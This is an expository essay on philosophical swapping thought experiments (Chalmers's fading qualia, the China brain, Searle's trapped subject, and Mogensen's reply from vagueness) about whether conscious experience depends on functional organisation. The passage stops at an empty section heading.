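# Swapping Thought Experiments and Whether Experience Depends on Functional Organisation

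## What the argument tests and how it is built

Swapping arguments are thought experiments in the philosophy of mind about whether conscious experience depends on the material of a brain or only on how its parts affect one another. In a typical case, a surgeon replaces some of a person's neurons with silicon chips that do the same work, and the question is what would happen to the person's experience. David Chalmers gave the best-known versions in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). He used them to argue that a silicon copy of a brain would have exactly the same experiences as the brain if it reproduced the pattern of cause and effect among the neurons.

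Chalmers assumes that experience has some physical basis and asks which physical properties matter. Some philosophers and scientists have proposed the biochemistry of neurons, and others have proposed quantum effects. Chalmers proposes a more abstract property that a brain could share with a machine.

### Experience and functional organisation

A phenomenal property, or quale (plural qualia), is what an experience is like for the one who has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* uses the example of three colour patches, one vermilion, one crimson and one turquoise. For someone with normal colour vision, seeing the crimson patch is more like seeing the vermilion one than like seeing the turquoise one. Qualia are the respects in which such experiences resemble and differ from each other, and they are properties of the experiences rather than the patches. Chalmers uses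 "red experience" to mean the kind of colour experience he usually has when he looks at red things.

Some philosophers use "qualia" to mean something more specific. Frank Jackson reserves the word for features of experience that no physical information captures, and Daniel Dennett, who thinks philosophers invented qualia, takes it to mean something private and ineffable. The swapping arguments require only the basic meaning, without these additions.

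Functional organisation is the pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts, inputs and outputs. To specify one, Chalmers lists three things:

1. a number of components;
2. for each component, a number of possible states;
3. rules of dependence, which fix how each component's next state depends on the previous states of all the components and on the inputs, and how the outputs depend on the previous states.

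Nothing else about the components matters, including what they are made of. The list requires little. For example, a toy system might have two components, A and B, each either on or off. A comes on if there is an input or if B was on a moment before. B comes on if A was on a moment before. The system emits a signal if B was on a moment before.

| Now | Next, without input | Next, with input | Signal at the next step |
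|---|---|---|---|
| both off | both off | only A on | no |
| only A on | only B on | both on | no |
| only B on | only A on | only A on | yes |
| both on | both on | both on | yes |

If both parts start off, a single brief input makes activity alternate between A and B indefinitely, with an output signal at every second step. Two neurons that excite each other could do this, with "on" meaning firing. Two chips joined by wires could do it too, with "on" meaning a high voltage. The table is true of both pairs, so both realise the same functional organisation. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, writes such systems as lists of component states with a rule for each entry. In that notation the toy system is ([I], [A, B]) → ([I or B, A], [B]), where I is the input and the brackets after the arrow give the next states of A and B, then the output. He adds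 that each entry should normally correspond to a distinct region of the physical system.

The table also covers situations that never occur. A pair of chips that stays off all day still has this organisation, because A would have come on if an input had arrived. Ned Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) makes the same point about functional organisation in general. A system's organisation at a given moment depends on what it would have done with other inputs or in other states, so a system could have a functional organisation even if it existed only for an instant.

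Two systems are functional isomorphs when they share the same organisation at a fine enough grain and are in corresponding states at the time in question. If activity is circulating in the pair of neurons while both chips are off, the pairs are not isomorphs at that moment, even if their tables agree. Chalmers's example is a sleeping twin, who has the same wiring as his waking brother but certainly not the same experiences. The grain matters because any system has many organisations, depending on how finely one divides it. A description of a brain as only two interacting hemispheres, for instance, would fit a great many unlike brains. Chalmers requires a description fine enough to determine all the behaviour the system is able and disposed to produce. For brains, he thinks the level of single neurons is probably fine enough, and perhaps a coarser level would be too.

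The clause about grain is looser than it looks, because a single dial with four positions, built to obey the table above, would respond to inputs exactly as the pair does despite having only one part. Early functionalists worked with descriptions of this sort. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam identified mental states with entries in a machine table, which lists an output and a next state for every combination of current state and input. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, read Chalmers as requiring the copy to preserve the causal relations among the internal states as well as the machine table. His examples fit that reading, since he replaces neurons and keeps their connections.

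Chalmers's principle of organisational invariance is that if a system has conscious experiences, then every functional isomorph of it has qualitatively identical experiences. Mogensen (2025) points out in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that this conditional could be true even if the laws of nature allowed no isomorph of a brain except another brain of neurons and glia (the brain's supporting cells). Someone who doubts that chips could ever do everything neurons do can therefore still accept the principle.

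Functional isomorphs can differ in many properties. Chalmers notes that a computer can go through the same pattern of state changes as a stomach without digesting anything. The dispute is over whether experience is like digestion in this respect.

### Absent and inverted qualia

Invariance can fail in two ways. An isomorph of a conscious being might have no experience at all, which philosophers call absent qualia, or it might have experiences of a different kind, which they call inverted qualia.

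The most famous example of the first is Block's population of China. In it, a body that looks human has a radio link in place of a brain. A billion people with two-way radios each handle one line of the machine table that describes you. Satellites display a letter that stands for the current state of the whole system. When a certain letter is displayed and a certain input arrives, one citizen sends a certain output and changes the letter. Together the citizens carry out the whole table for an hour. Block doubts that there would be anything it is like to be this system. An isomorph at the level of neurons would need one person per neuron, and since a brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, that would take about a hundred times as many people as Block enlists. The same doubt applies to both versions, and John Searle raised it about water pipes and wind machines.

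The idea of inverted qualia goes back to John Locke, who in 1689 imagined a man in whom violets produce the appearance that marigolds produce in other people. The man would still call violets blue and marigolds yellow, so nobody would find out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a simple exchange of blue and yellow would be detectable in normal human vision, because the most vivid yellows are lighter than the most vivid blues, and the inverted subject would report the reverse. Block and others reply that there could be creatures whose colour range lacks this asymmetry. To count against functionalism, the two subjects must be functional isomorphs, not just behave alike, and one must see, for example, blue where the other sees red.

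Intuition is nearly all the evidence for either case, and people's intuitions conflict. Chalmers grants that a conscious nation sounds bizarre, but he answers that a mass of neurons sounds no more promising, and yet brains are conscious. Block had anticipated this reply, and he agreed that a "hunk of quivering gray stuff" is no more obviously capable of having qualia than a crowd of little men. But he argued that we can set aside the doubt about brains because we know that we have both brains and qualia, while we have no such knowledge about nations. He added that the nation's screams and winces are poor evidence of pain, because its designers built it to mimic us. These are good reasons to keep doubting that the nation is conscious, but they are not evidence that it feels nothing. An experiment would hardly help, since an isomorph of a person gives the same answers as the person whether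 or not it feels anything. Chalmers calls the result a stand-off and offers the swapping cases as a way to break it.

### Which kind of possibility is in dispute

Block and Chalmers are arguing about slightly different claims, because "possible" has several senses. Three matter here, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) gives an example of each.

- Something is logically possible if there is no contradiction in it. A married bachelor is logically impossible, given what "bachelor" means.
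- Something is metaphysically possible if the world could have been that way, given what the things in it essentially are. You could not have had different parents, because a child of other parents would not have been you.
- Something is nomologically possible if the actual laws of nature allow it. Travel faster than light is nomologically impossible, though a story about it need not contradict itself. Chalmers also calls this kind of possibility empirical or natural.

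On the common view, an idea can be conceptually coherent even if what it describes is impossible. A person who knew no chemistry could coherently suppose that gold has atomic number 78, because reasoning alone does not reveal that the number is 79. But gold with atomic number 78 is impossible, because a substance with that number would not be gold. This distinction weakens one argument for inverted qualia. Block and Jerry Fodor supported the possibility of functionally identical subjects with inverted qualia by saying that the idea is conceptually coherent, but its coherence does not guarantee that such subjects could exist.

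Block writes that "Metaphysical possibility is all my argument requires", and he is right, because his target is the thesis that a mental state such as pain is identical to a functional state. If the two were identical, nothing could be in the functional state without being in pain, under any laws of nature. One metaphysically possible nation without qualia would therefore refute the thesis. Chalmers does not try to settle that dispute. He finds it hard to deny that absent and inverted qualia are at least intelligible, and he maintains only that the laws of the actual world rule them out. He says that a world without relativity is intelligible too, and that this does not falsify Einstein's theory. So Chalmers could be right that qualia and functional states always go together in our world, even if Block is right that they are not identical.

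Chalmers gives two reasons for stopping at the weaker claim. The first is that the outcomes he calls absurd, such as an experience that changes while its owner notices nothing, seem to involve no contradiction. The second would apply even if they did. His arguments start from the empirical premise that a system with a certain organisation, a human brain, has a certain experience. If the outcomes were contradictory, it would follow logically that if one system with that organisation has the experience, all of them do. It would still not follow logically that any of them does, because that depends on the empirical premise.

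Chalmers calls his conclusion nonreductive functionalism. On this view, functional organisation suffices for experience under the laws of nature. The view leaves open whether experience is anything over and above that organisation, so people on both sides of the mind-body debate can accept it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Qualia* describes dualism as the view that the mind is a fundamentally different kind of thing from bodies and brains, and physicalism as the view that mental states are fundamentally physical. The dualists Chalmers has in mind believe in special properties of experience, not a separate soul. They can attribute invariance to contingent laws, like the law of gravity, that tie those properties to physical systems. A physicalist can accept the same regularity and hold that no extra laws are needed. The two sides disagree about how strong the connection between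 brain and experience is, while Chalmers's principle concerns which physical properties experience varies with.

Not every physicalist can agree, however. Mogensen describes a biological theory on which consciousness essentially is a certain organisation of neural tissue, much as water essentially is H<sub>2</sub>O. On that theory, a silicon isomorph would have no experiences. The swapping cases challenge this sort of view.

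### The steps of the argument

The cases vary in what someone swaps and how quickly, but they follow a common plan.

1. Deny invariance. Suppose that some functional isomorph of a conscious person has no experience, or a different kind of experience, because of its material.
2. Build the intermediate cases. Between the person and the isomorph, describe systems that contain more and more of the new material. All of them keep the original organisation.
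3. Swap. Take the person through some or all of these systems by replacing parts with their functional equivalents. Since the two ends of the series differ in experience, experience must change somewhere along the way.
4. Compare experience with judgement. The organisation has stayed the same, so the subject behaves as before and makes the same judgements, including the judgement that nothing has changed.
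5. Call this implausible. A rational person who is paying attention should be able to notice a significant change in their own experience.
6. Reject the supposition in step 1.

In one version, a surgeon replaces neurons one by one until none remain. In another, a switch transfers the work of a neural circuit to a silicon circuit and back.

Step 4 follows from the definition of an isomorph if judging is a matter of how a system functions, since judgements then cannot change while the functioning stays fixed. Chalmers thinks the step holds even without that view of judgement, because the swap does not change the processing and he sees no way for a new thought such as "My qualia just flipped" to arise. Step 5, the noticing principle, is not guaranteed by any definition. Chalmers bases it on what we know of conscious beings, who can generally form accurate judgements about their experience unless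 something distracts them or impairs their reason. An opponent can reply that all those beings have ordinary brains, so the principle may not extend to a partly silicon brain.

Speaks (2018), in *Fading qualia and dancing qualia*, reduces the neuron-by-neuron version to two premises. The first is that if absent qualia are empirically possible, then so are fading qualia, in which experience weakens while judgement and behaviour stay the same. The second is that fading qualia are not empirically possible. It follows that absent qualia are not empirically possible either. The inference is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the premises.

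Some writers present the replacement argument as an induction. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026), which attacks functionalism, gives this version: replacing one neuron is a negligible change and leaves consciousness as it was, the same is true of the next neuron, and so the final silicon brain is conscious. An opponent of invariance has no reason to grant the first step, and Chalmers does not need it. He allows that experience may change as the replacement proceeds, but objects to what that change would have to be like.

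### The sense of "absurd"

A reductio ad absurdum refutes a claim by deriving an unacceptable consequence from it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductio ad Absurdum* distinguishes three kinds, according to whether the consequence is a self-contradiction, a falsehood, or merely an implausibility. Logicians and mathematicians usually mean the first. For example, if dividing a nonzero number x by zero gave a definite result Q, then x would equal 0 × Q, which is 0. This contradicts the assumption that x is not zero, so there can be no such result.

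Chalmers's argument is of the third kind. Someone who insists that absent or inverted qualia are possible can consistently accept that a person's experience might change drastically without the person noticing. Chalmers acknowledges this, but he thinks such an opponent has to accept more than one might have expected. Whether that is too much to accept is a question of comparative plausibility.

Block stated a rule for arguments of this type when he used one against functionalism. We should reject a doctrine that leads to an absurd conclusion if we have no independent reason to believe the conclusion, no way to explain the absurdity away, and no good reason to believe the doctrine. He applied the rule to the conclusion that a nation of radio operators has qualia. It applies equally to someone who denies invariance and so has to accept changes in experience that nobody can notice. That person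 could weaken Chalmers's argument with independent evidence that people miss large changes in their own experience, an explanation of why the idea only seems absurd, or a strong case for the importance of biology.

Chalmers remarks that conclusive proof is generally not available on the subject of consciousness, where one cannot even disprove the hypothesis that there is only one conscious being. He compares his cases to Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in which a cat's survival depends on a single quantum event. On one reading of quantum theory, the cat is neither definitely alive nor definitely dead until someone looks. The thought experiment did not settle which interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct, but every interpretation has to account for it, and some accounts are more plausible than others. Chalmers expects that theories of consciousness will likewise have to account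 for a half-replaced brain, and that some will do so more plausibly than others.

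## Replacing neurons one at a time

Other philosophers described half-replaced brains before Chalmers did, in a debate that was mainly about meaning.

### Forerunners

The debate began with the Chinese room thought experiment in Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for answering Chinese messages with Chinese symbols. His answers satisfy the people outside, but he doesn't understand the messages or his answers. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. He held that a machine could think only if it had internal causal powers equivalent to those of a brain.

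Pylyshyn (1980), in *The ‘causal power’ of machines*, replied that on this view two systems could function identically and still differ in their causal powers. It would follow, he argued, that if someone replaced more and more of your brain cells with chips, each giving the same outputs as the cell it replaced for the same inputs, you would keep speaking exactly as you do now but eventually stop meaning anything by it. Your words would be "just certain noises that circuits caused you to make". Pylyshyn thought this an astonishing thing to believe, but he did not try to prove that it could not happen.

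Searle's position differed slightly from the one Pylyshyn attacked. In The New York Review of Books, he wrote that any other system that causes consciousness must share the brain's power to cause it, a claim he hoped sounded tautological. He denied holding that a computer could not be conscious because it has transistors instead of neurons. On his view, chips might have the power to cause consciousness, but we can't infer that they do just because they run the same program.

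Chalmers also names Steven Savitt and T. Cuda among his predecessors. Savitt's 1982 commentary brought neuron replacement into the dispute over the "brain simulator reply" to Searle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes this reply as the claim that a computer would understand Chinese if its program matched every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Cuda's 1985 paper opposed what its title calls "neural chauvinism", the idea that only neurons can give rise to a mind.

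Arnold Zuboff argues for a similar conclusion without replacing neurons gradually. In *What Is a Mind?* he imagines a gadget that replaces the whole visual cortex, the area at the back of the brain that receives signals from the eyes. The rest of the person's mental activity would continue as before. Zuboff thinks it would be absurd for this to happen if the person's visual experience were different, so he concludes that the experience must be the same. Chalmers, by contrast, asks what someone partway through the replacement would experience.

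### From Dave to Robot

In his 1995 paper, Chalmers starts with himself. Mogensen, following Chalmers's later book, calls this person Dave. Dave is at a basketball game, surrounded by shouting fans. The players' uniforms are bright red and yellow, the air smells of junk food, and Dave has a throbbing headache. Robot is Dave's functional isomorph, with silicon chips in place of neurons. For the reductio, we assume that Robot experiences nothing. Chalmers then describes a series of systems between Dave and Robot.

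1. A chip replaces one neuron. Tiny transducers convert the incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital form, the chip computes a response, and effectors convert the response back into electrical and chemical signals.
2. Chips replace two neighbouring neurons. The chips can now communicate digitally, so the transducers and effectors between them are unnecessary, and a standard digital connection takes their place.
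3. Chips replace larger and larger groups of neighbouring neurons. Within each group no biochemistry remains, except at the edges, where chips meet neurons.
4. No neurons remain. Transducers and effectors connect the chips to the body, and the system is essentially a copy of Robot.

If the brain's supporting cells also do some of the processing, Chalmers replaces them too. Every system in the series shares Dave's organisation at the level of neurons. The changes go beyond the insides of cells, since some of the chemical signals between them disappear from the second case on. Losing these signals doesn't change the organisation, because it depends only on which states lead to which, not on the physical means by which one state affects another.

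Since Dave has rich experience and Robot has none, experience must end somewhere in the series. Chalmers thinks it could either vanish at a single step (suddenly disappearing qualia) or weaken over many steps (fading qualia), and that there is no third way. Suppose Dave scores 1 for vividness, Robot scores 0, and no single replacement lowers the score by more than 0.01. The first system to score 0.5 or less must then score at least 0.49, because the system before it scored above 0.5, so its experience is about half as vivid as Dave's. Only a large drop at one step could avoid this. The calculation assumes that every system has a definite score, which Mogensen disputes.

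Chalmers considers a sudden loss of experience very unlikely, though he admits that his arguments don't disprove it. If one neuron made all the difference, a surgeon could make a whole field of experience disappear and return by swapping that neuron for its chip and back again. The laws connecting brains with experience would contain a jump unlike anything in the known laws of nature. He points out that when small causes have large effects elsewhere, the effect still passes through intermediate values, which in this case would mean that experience fades. The place of the jump would also be arbitrary, since there is no evident reason why experience should vanish when half the neurons are left rather than a quarter. One could even replace the critical neuron bit by bit, and then a difference of a few molecules would determine whether someone had a vivid experience or none.

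### Joe's mistake

The alternative is that experience fades gradually. To test this, Chalmers describes a system about halfway along the series, which he calls Joe. Where Dave sees bright red, Joe sees a faded pink. Joe hears the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble and feels his headache as the mildest twinge. He has also lost many distinctions, so shades of red that look different to Dave look the same to him. Chalmers adds this detail because if every distinction survived until the end and they all vanished together, that would be another sudden loss.

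Joe nevertheless behaves exactly like Dave. He exclaims about the bright uniforms, complains about the noise, and claims to see many subtly different reds. If a system's judgments depend only on how it functions, he also sincerely judges that these things are true. Chalmers concludes that Joe is wrong about everything he is experiencing and has no way to find out.

Joe's mistake is about his present experience. He need not remember being Dave, or ever have been Dave, because Chalmers describes a range of systems and not necessarily the history of one patient. This helps the argument, because a person who compares an experience with an earlier one might misremember the earlier one.

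The argument relies on Joe because Robot's case is less troubling. Robot also reports bright colours without experiencing them, but Chalmers allows that "there is nobody in there to be wrong". Mogensen notes that anyone who denies organisational invariance has already accepted that a system like Robot is possible. Joe, by contrast, is conscious and thinks clearly.

Chalmers considers some ordinary cases in which experience is weaker, and finds that functioning is weaker too. A person falling asleep does not usually believe he is wide awake and having intense experiences. Dogs experience colour less richly than people do, and they are also worse at telling colours apart. Joe is different, because his visual system distinguishes wavelengths as finely as Dave's does. Some blind patients deny that they are blind, but Chalmers sets them aside because their reasoning is impaired.

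Chalmers says that Joe suffers from no "functional pathology", since he has the same organisation as the healthy Dave. According to Mogensen, Block objected in 2023 that, on a natural reading, something has gone badly wrong with the processes by which Joe examines his own experience, because they give him false results. Defining health as having the right organisation would assume part of what is in dispute. Similarly, a compass next to a magnet works perfectly in one sense, since its needle turns as freely as ever, but it no longer shows where north is. Mogensen thinks the objection is fair, though he also finds Joe's situation bizarre and would not be surprised if someone repaired the argument. Even without the word "pathology", Chalmers can say that Joe draws the same inferences as Dave and seems perfectly sensible in conversation. It would be strange if such a person were completely wrong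 about what he is experiencing.

### Searle's trapped subject

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle imagined a different outcome, in which the subject is aware that their experience is disappearing. As silicon replaces more of your brain, the area of your conscious experience shrinks. Doctors hold up a red object and ask you to describe it. You try to shout that you are going blind, but you hear yourself calmly say that you see a red object, and you cannot stop it. Eventually your experience shrinks to nothing, though your outward behaviour never changes.

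If this could happen, experience could fade while the patient's beliefs about it remained true, but those beliefs would have no effect on what he says. Searle also suggested that the implants might gradually paralyse the patient. Chalmers considers this irrelevant, because a paralysed patient no longer has the original organisation, so the invariance principle does not apply to him.

Chalmers answers that nothing in the trapped subject's brain corresponds to his new beliefs. The subject is amazed, wants to cry out, and thinks that he is going blind. Dave had none of these thoughts, yet the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did in Dave, where they helped to support thoughts about basketball. Searle would hardly want to attribute the new thoughts to the chips. Chalmers grants that a change of material might conceivably turn a few experiences from red to blue, but he finds it much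 harder to believe that it could turn the thought "Nice basketball game" into "I seem to be stuck in a bad horror movie!"

The strength of this reply depends on what a belief is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that functionalists define a mental state by its causal relations to stimulation, behaviour and other mental states. The belief that one is going blind would then be, roughly, a state that is caused by loss of sight and leads one to ask for help. Nothing in the trapped subject plays this role, so on this account he does not have the belief. Someone could accept this account of belief and still deny that it is true of experience.

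Chalmers wants his reply to persuade even people who reject functionalism about belief. He says that beliefs must be reflected in some process in the system, even if they do not show in behaviour, unless one is a very strong kind of dualist. Saying only that beliefs depend on the physical state of the brain would not be enough, because an opponent could say that the trapped subject's beliefs differ from Dave's because his brain contains silicon. Perhaps the remaining neurons support a new thought once the neurons around them have been replaced. Chalmers replies that the rules linking brains to beliefs would then be arbitrary, because the same organisation would produce the thought "pretty colors!" in neurons and "Alas!" in silicon.

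Searle's story is even harder to accept because the new beliefs would also have to be true. Ordinary blindness changes what happens in the brain, and those changes lead the person to believe that he is blind. The trapped subject loses his visual experience without any change in processing. If he still came to believe that he was going blind, rather than deaf, the belief would be correct only by coincidence.

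An opponent could better reply that Joe loses beliefs without gaining any. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle connected meaning with consciousness. If he was right, Joe's words might lose their meaning as his experience fades, the result that astonished Pylyshyn. Joe would say "bright red" without quite judging that anything looks bright red, so he would not be mistaken. This reply would avoid both the horror story and the massive error, but the opponent would have to accept that a man who is still partly conscious, and who talks and reasons as well as anyone, does not really think what he seems to be thinking.

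The entry also describes the view that the meaning of our words depends on their causal connections with the world. Hilary Putnam, for example, argued that a brain that had always lived in a vat could not use the word "vat" to refer to vats. On this view, internal organisation alone does not determine what a person believes. But this does not help Searle, because Dave and Joe have the same surroundings and similar connections to them.

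The philosophy blog Vacchablogga points out a subtler difficulty. Some philosophers, including Chalmers, think that an experience can be part of a judgement about it. Suppose Joe attends to the pink he is seeing and thinks, "My experience is like *this*." The pink is then part of what he thinks, so his judgement differs from Dave's and may well be true. Chalmers could not insist that the two men make the same judgement without assuming they have the same experience, which is what he is trying to prove.

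Vacchablogga's solution is to use only judgements about whether one's experience has changed over time, and to assume that organisation determines those judgements. The argument then requires one person to go through the replacement and compare his present experience with his earlier experience, so it relies on memory after all. It might avoid this by using another of Joe's claims, that he sees many different shades of red. If his experience of them is a uniform pink, it is hard to see how that experience could make the claim true.

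### Why the argument is not a heap paradox

The inductive version of the replacement argument has the form of a sorites, or heap paradox, in which a series of tiny steps leads to a surprising conclusion. A million grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap. If we apply this rule repeatedly, we have to call a single grain a heap. Chalmers says that such arguments get their force by ignoring the borderline cases between heaps and non-heaps. His own version of the replacement argument, which lets experience fade along the way, does not have this form.

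The two arguments use different premises about small steps:

- A sorites about consciousness would assume that if a system is conscious, it remains conscious after one more replacement.
- Chalmers assumes that one more replacement cannot take a system from vivid experience to none.

Chalmers's assumption is weaker, because it allows small losses to add up. It even allows the replacement of one neuron to end experience, if the experience was already very faint. Mogensen makes the same point, but wonders whether Chalmers believes this is possible. Elsewhere Chalmers has written that it would be odd if a system with n elements could not be conscious but one with n + 1 could. That remark would support something close to the sorites premise. But the fading argument does not use it, so Chalmers can answer the objection whether or not the remark is correct.

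### Homunculi and written records

Chalmers chose silicon only as an example. The argument works for any two isomorphs as long as a series of small steps connects them and every step preserves the organisation. He therefore applies it to Block's nation of radio operators. In this version, a homunculus, or tiny person, takes over the work of one of your neurons, then another takes over the next, and so on until your head contains a network of tiny people. People of normal size could also do the same work outside your head by radio. If the final network had no experience, then somewhere in the series there would be a partly replaced brain whose owner had faded experience and was wrong about it.

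Next, Chalmers reduces the number of homunculi. Some take on two tasks, then more, and they keep written records of each component's state. Eventually a single homunculus does everything by reading and updating the records, which closely resembles the Chinese room. Chalmers concludes that if the causal organisation is preserved, the system has experiences, even if that organisation consists of relations among marks on paper. He does not expect the homunculus to have these experiences, because it is only "a sort of causal facilitator".

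The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that connects Searle's room to a living brain. Otto has a disease that disables one of his neurons, and surgeons install a remotely controlled artificial neuron beside it. When neighbouring cells stimulate the artificial neuron, a light goes on in the Chinese room. Searle, who does not know what the light means, adjusts valves and switches according to his program. A radio signal then makes the artificial neuron release the chemicals the natural one would have released. As Otto's disease gets worse, Searle takes over more of his neurons. Nobody else can tell the difference. The question is whether Otto would notice, and if so, when and why.

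These cases give Chalmers another reply to people who say that a conscious nation is absurd. Besides pointing out that a conscious brain is strange too, he can ask them at what point in the series experience would be lost, and whether they accept that someone like Joe could exist.

But the reasoning also works in reverse. If you are quite sure that a clerk with a pile of paper could never produce a headache, and only fairly sure that Joe is impossible, you should conclude that Joe is possible. The physicist Roger Penrose considered a version in which the people of India carry out the program, and found it very implausible that this would produce an understanding separate from the consciousness of the people doing the work. For readers who share his reaction, extending the argument beyond silicon makes invariance less believable.

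Part of this reaction may rest on a mistake about whose experience is in question. The philosopher David Cole suggests asking the Chinese room, in Chinese, how tall it is or what it had for breakfast. The answers would not be Searle's, because his memories and personality play no part in producing them. So Searle's ignorance of Chinese is poor evidence that no understanding is present. Likewise, the clerk might feel no headache even if the system did. This removes one reason to deny that the system is conscious, but it gives no reason to think that it is.

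The step to a single clerk is also more doubtful than the earlier steps. Neurons act on one another, and so do radio operators, but marks on paper do nothing until the clerk reads them. Jerry Fodor argued in 1991 that a system runs a program only if each symbol directly causes the next effect, with nobody in between. By that standard the clerk's records do not have the organisation of a brain, so invariance does not apply to them. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate reply to his argument and complained that Fodor gave no reason for it.

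Speed is another difficulty. A clerk who updated one record per second would need more than 3,000 years to update the records of 10<sup>11</sup> neurons once. Chalmers defines organisation by which states follow which, without specifying how quickly, so the clerk's slowness does not by itself make the organisation different. But the system could not control a body at a basketball game unless the body and the game slowed down to match.

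Someone who accepts the argument for silicon but rejects it for the clerk has to find a difference of this kind and show that the clerk's system lacks the brain's organisation. If the system has that organisation, Chalmers's reasoning about Joe applies to paper as much as to chips.

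## Sudden loss, gradual loss and borderline cases

Chalmers can limit the options to sudden loss and fading only if every system between Dave and Robot has a definite level of vividness, even if that level is zero. Mogensen thinks there may be no fact about whether some of these systems experience anything, and he uses a statue to illustrate how this could be so.

### From bronze to gold

A bronze of Aristotle stands on a pedestal. His admirers replace the metal with gold, one tiny piece at a time, without changing the statue's shape. At first there is a bronze on the pedestal, and at the end there is only gold. Somewhere in between, it is indeterminate whether there is a bronze there, because the word "bronze" neither clearly applies to the mixture nor clearly fails to apply. But there is never a bronze of anyone other than Aristotle on the pedestal.

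Mogensen thinks the same could be true of Dave if a biological theory of consciousness is correct. On the theory he has in mind, Dave's experience of the basketball game is a certain pattern of activity across his brain, and any different experience would be a different pattern of brain activity. The chips preserve the pattern and change only the material, just as the admirers preserve Aristotle's shape. So the pattern never becomes that of someone who sees tepid pink. Instead, it becomes unclear whether a pattern that runs partly through silicon is still brain activity. The series then has three stages:

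1. While most of the neurons remain, the subject definitely has Dave's experience.
2. After many replacements, it is indeterminate whether the subject has Dave's experience, and he definitely has no other. It is therefore indeterminate whether he experiences anything.
3. When few or no neurons remain, the subject definitely does not have Dave's experience, and he still has no other. He therefore experiences nothing.

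At no stage does anyone definitely see pink while claiming to see bright red. The series contains nobody who matches Chalmers's description of Joe.

"Indeterminate" here means neither true nor false, rather than unknown. Mogensen uses an account of vagueness that allows for such sentences, which philosophers say have truth-value gaps. "He is bald", said of a man with thinning hair, could be one. On one version of the account, a sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its vague words precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither.

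For example, suppose we number the systems from 0 to 100 by the percentage of the brain that surgeons have replaced with silicon. Suppose also that an acceptable definition of "brain activity" can set the maximum share of silicon at any whole percentage from 30 to 69, which gives 40 definitions.

| System | Definitions on which it has Dave's experience | "It has Dave's experience" |
|---|---|---|
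| 0 to 30 | 40 of 40 | true |
| 31 | 39 of 40 | neither |
| 50 | 20 of 40 | neither |
| 69 | 1 of 40 | neither |
| 70 to 100 | 0 of 40 | false |

The statement "System 50 has Dave's experience and system 51 does not" is true on only one definition, the one that sets the maximum at 50. So the statement is not true, and neither is the corresponding statement about any other pair of neighbours. In this sense, experience does not suddenly disappear.

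Some philosophers also use the proportions in the middle column as degrees of truth. It would then be half true that system 50 has Dave's experience. The degree of truth falls slightly at each step, so the loss is gradual in one sense, but this does not mean the experience becomes less vivid. If it is half true that someone sees bright red, it does not follow that the red he sees is half as bright.

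Joe will still insist that he is definitely conscious, and he will not be right. Mogensen thinks this is no worse than Robot making the same false claim. The evidence for the noticing principle comes from people who are definitely conscious, and there is no agreed example of indeterminate consciousness to add to it.

### Whether consciousness has borderline cases

Mogensen's reply fails if it is always definite whether something is conscious. Chalmers and many other philosophers think it is. In *Vagueness and Zombies*, Simon compares consciousness to a light. A light can be brighter or dimmer, but if it gives off any light at all, it is on. Experience can likewise be more or less intense, but Simon denies that this makes it only partly true that someone is conscious. A review of Michael Tye's *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the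 same intuition, which suggests that doubtful cases reflect our limited knowledge of other minds. The reviewer adds that physicalism seems to give a good reason for the opposite conclusion.

Simon also has an argument that does not depend on the comparison with light. He claims that for every borderline case of a word, some description would let a sufficiently competent speaker see why the case is borderline. If you tell such a speaker that a man is five feet ten, she can see why he is a borderline case of "tall", at least in some conversations. But whatever physical description we give of a creature, we can conceive of a zombie, a creature with no experience at all, that fits it. A description that could fit a definitely unconscious creature cannot show us that something is on the borderline of consciousness. Simon argues that other kinds of description fail too, and concludes that there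 are no borderline cases of consciousness. His argument requires only that zombies are conceivable, not that they are possible.

A biological theorist could question the claim about descriptions. If consciousness is a kind of brain activity, as water is H<sub>2</sub>O, then scientists have to discover this. Someone could use the word "conscious" correctly and still not see why a half-silicon brain is a borderline case. People who knew no chemistry could likewise use the word "water" correctly, but they could not have told from a chemical formula whether a substance was a borderline case of water.

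On the other side, Godfrey-Smith (2021), in *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience*, points out that nervous systems and behaviour evolved slowly. If materialism is true, he argues, it seems that experience must have arisen gradually too. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, sets out four options:

- nothing is conscious;
- everything is conscious;
- there is a sharp line between conscious and unconscious systems;
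- some systems are borderline cases.

Schwitzgebel finds it hard to believe that nothing is conscious or that everything is. He rejects a sharp line because most scientific theories base consciousness on something that comes in degrees. According to global workspace theories, for instance, information becomes conscious when it is widely available across the brain. He sees no reason to expect an exact threshold for how widely available it must be, and he notes that experimenters sometimes find brain activity halfway between the usual conscious and unconscious patterns.

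Someone who believes in a sharp line could say that the smallest amount of consciousness is tiny, like a single penny, which is definitely more than nothing but hardly affects what you can buy. This fits Chalmers's description of fading, in which experience becomes extremely faint before it ends. Schwitzgebel replies that it is hard to find an animal with so little consciousness. A lizard has complex visual abilities, so if it has any visual experience, it presumably sees more than one grey dot.

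Schwitzgebel agrees that we cannot imagine what borderline experience would be like. He argues that if we could, there would definitely be something it was like, so it would not be borderline. He compares this to looking for borderline bald people through a filter that shows only people who are definitely bald. We would find none even if they existed, because the filter would hide them.

Mogensen adds that the phrase "brain activity" is obviously vague, so anyone who identifies consciousness with brain activity should expect borderline cases of consciousness. Insisting that there are none comes close to assuming that their theory is false. This is a good answer to someone who relies only on the comparison with light, but it does not answer Simon, who argues from premises about language and conceivability.

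### Replacing the visual neurons first

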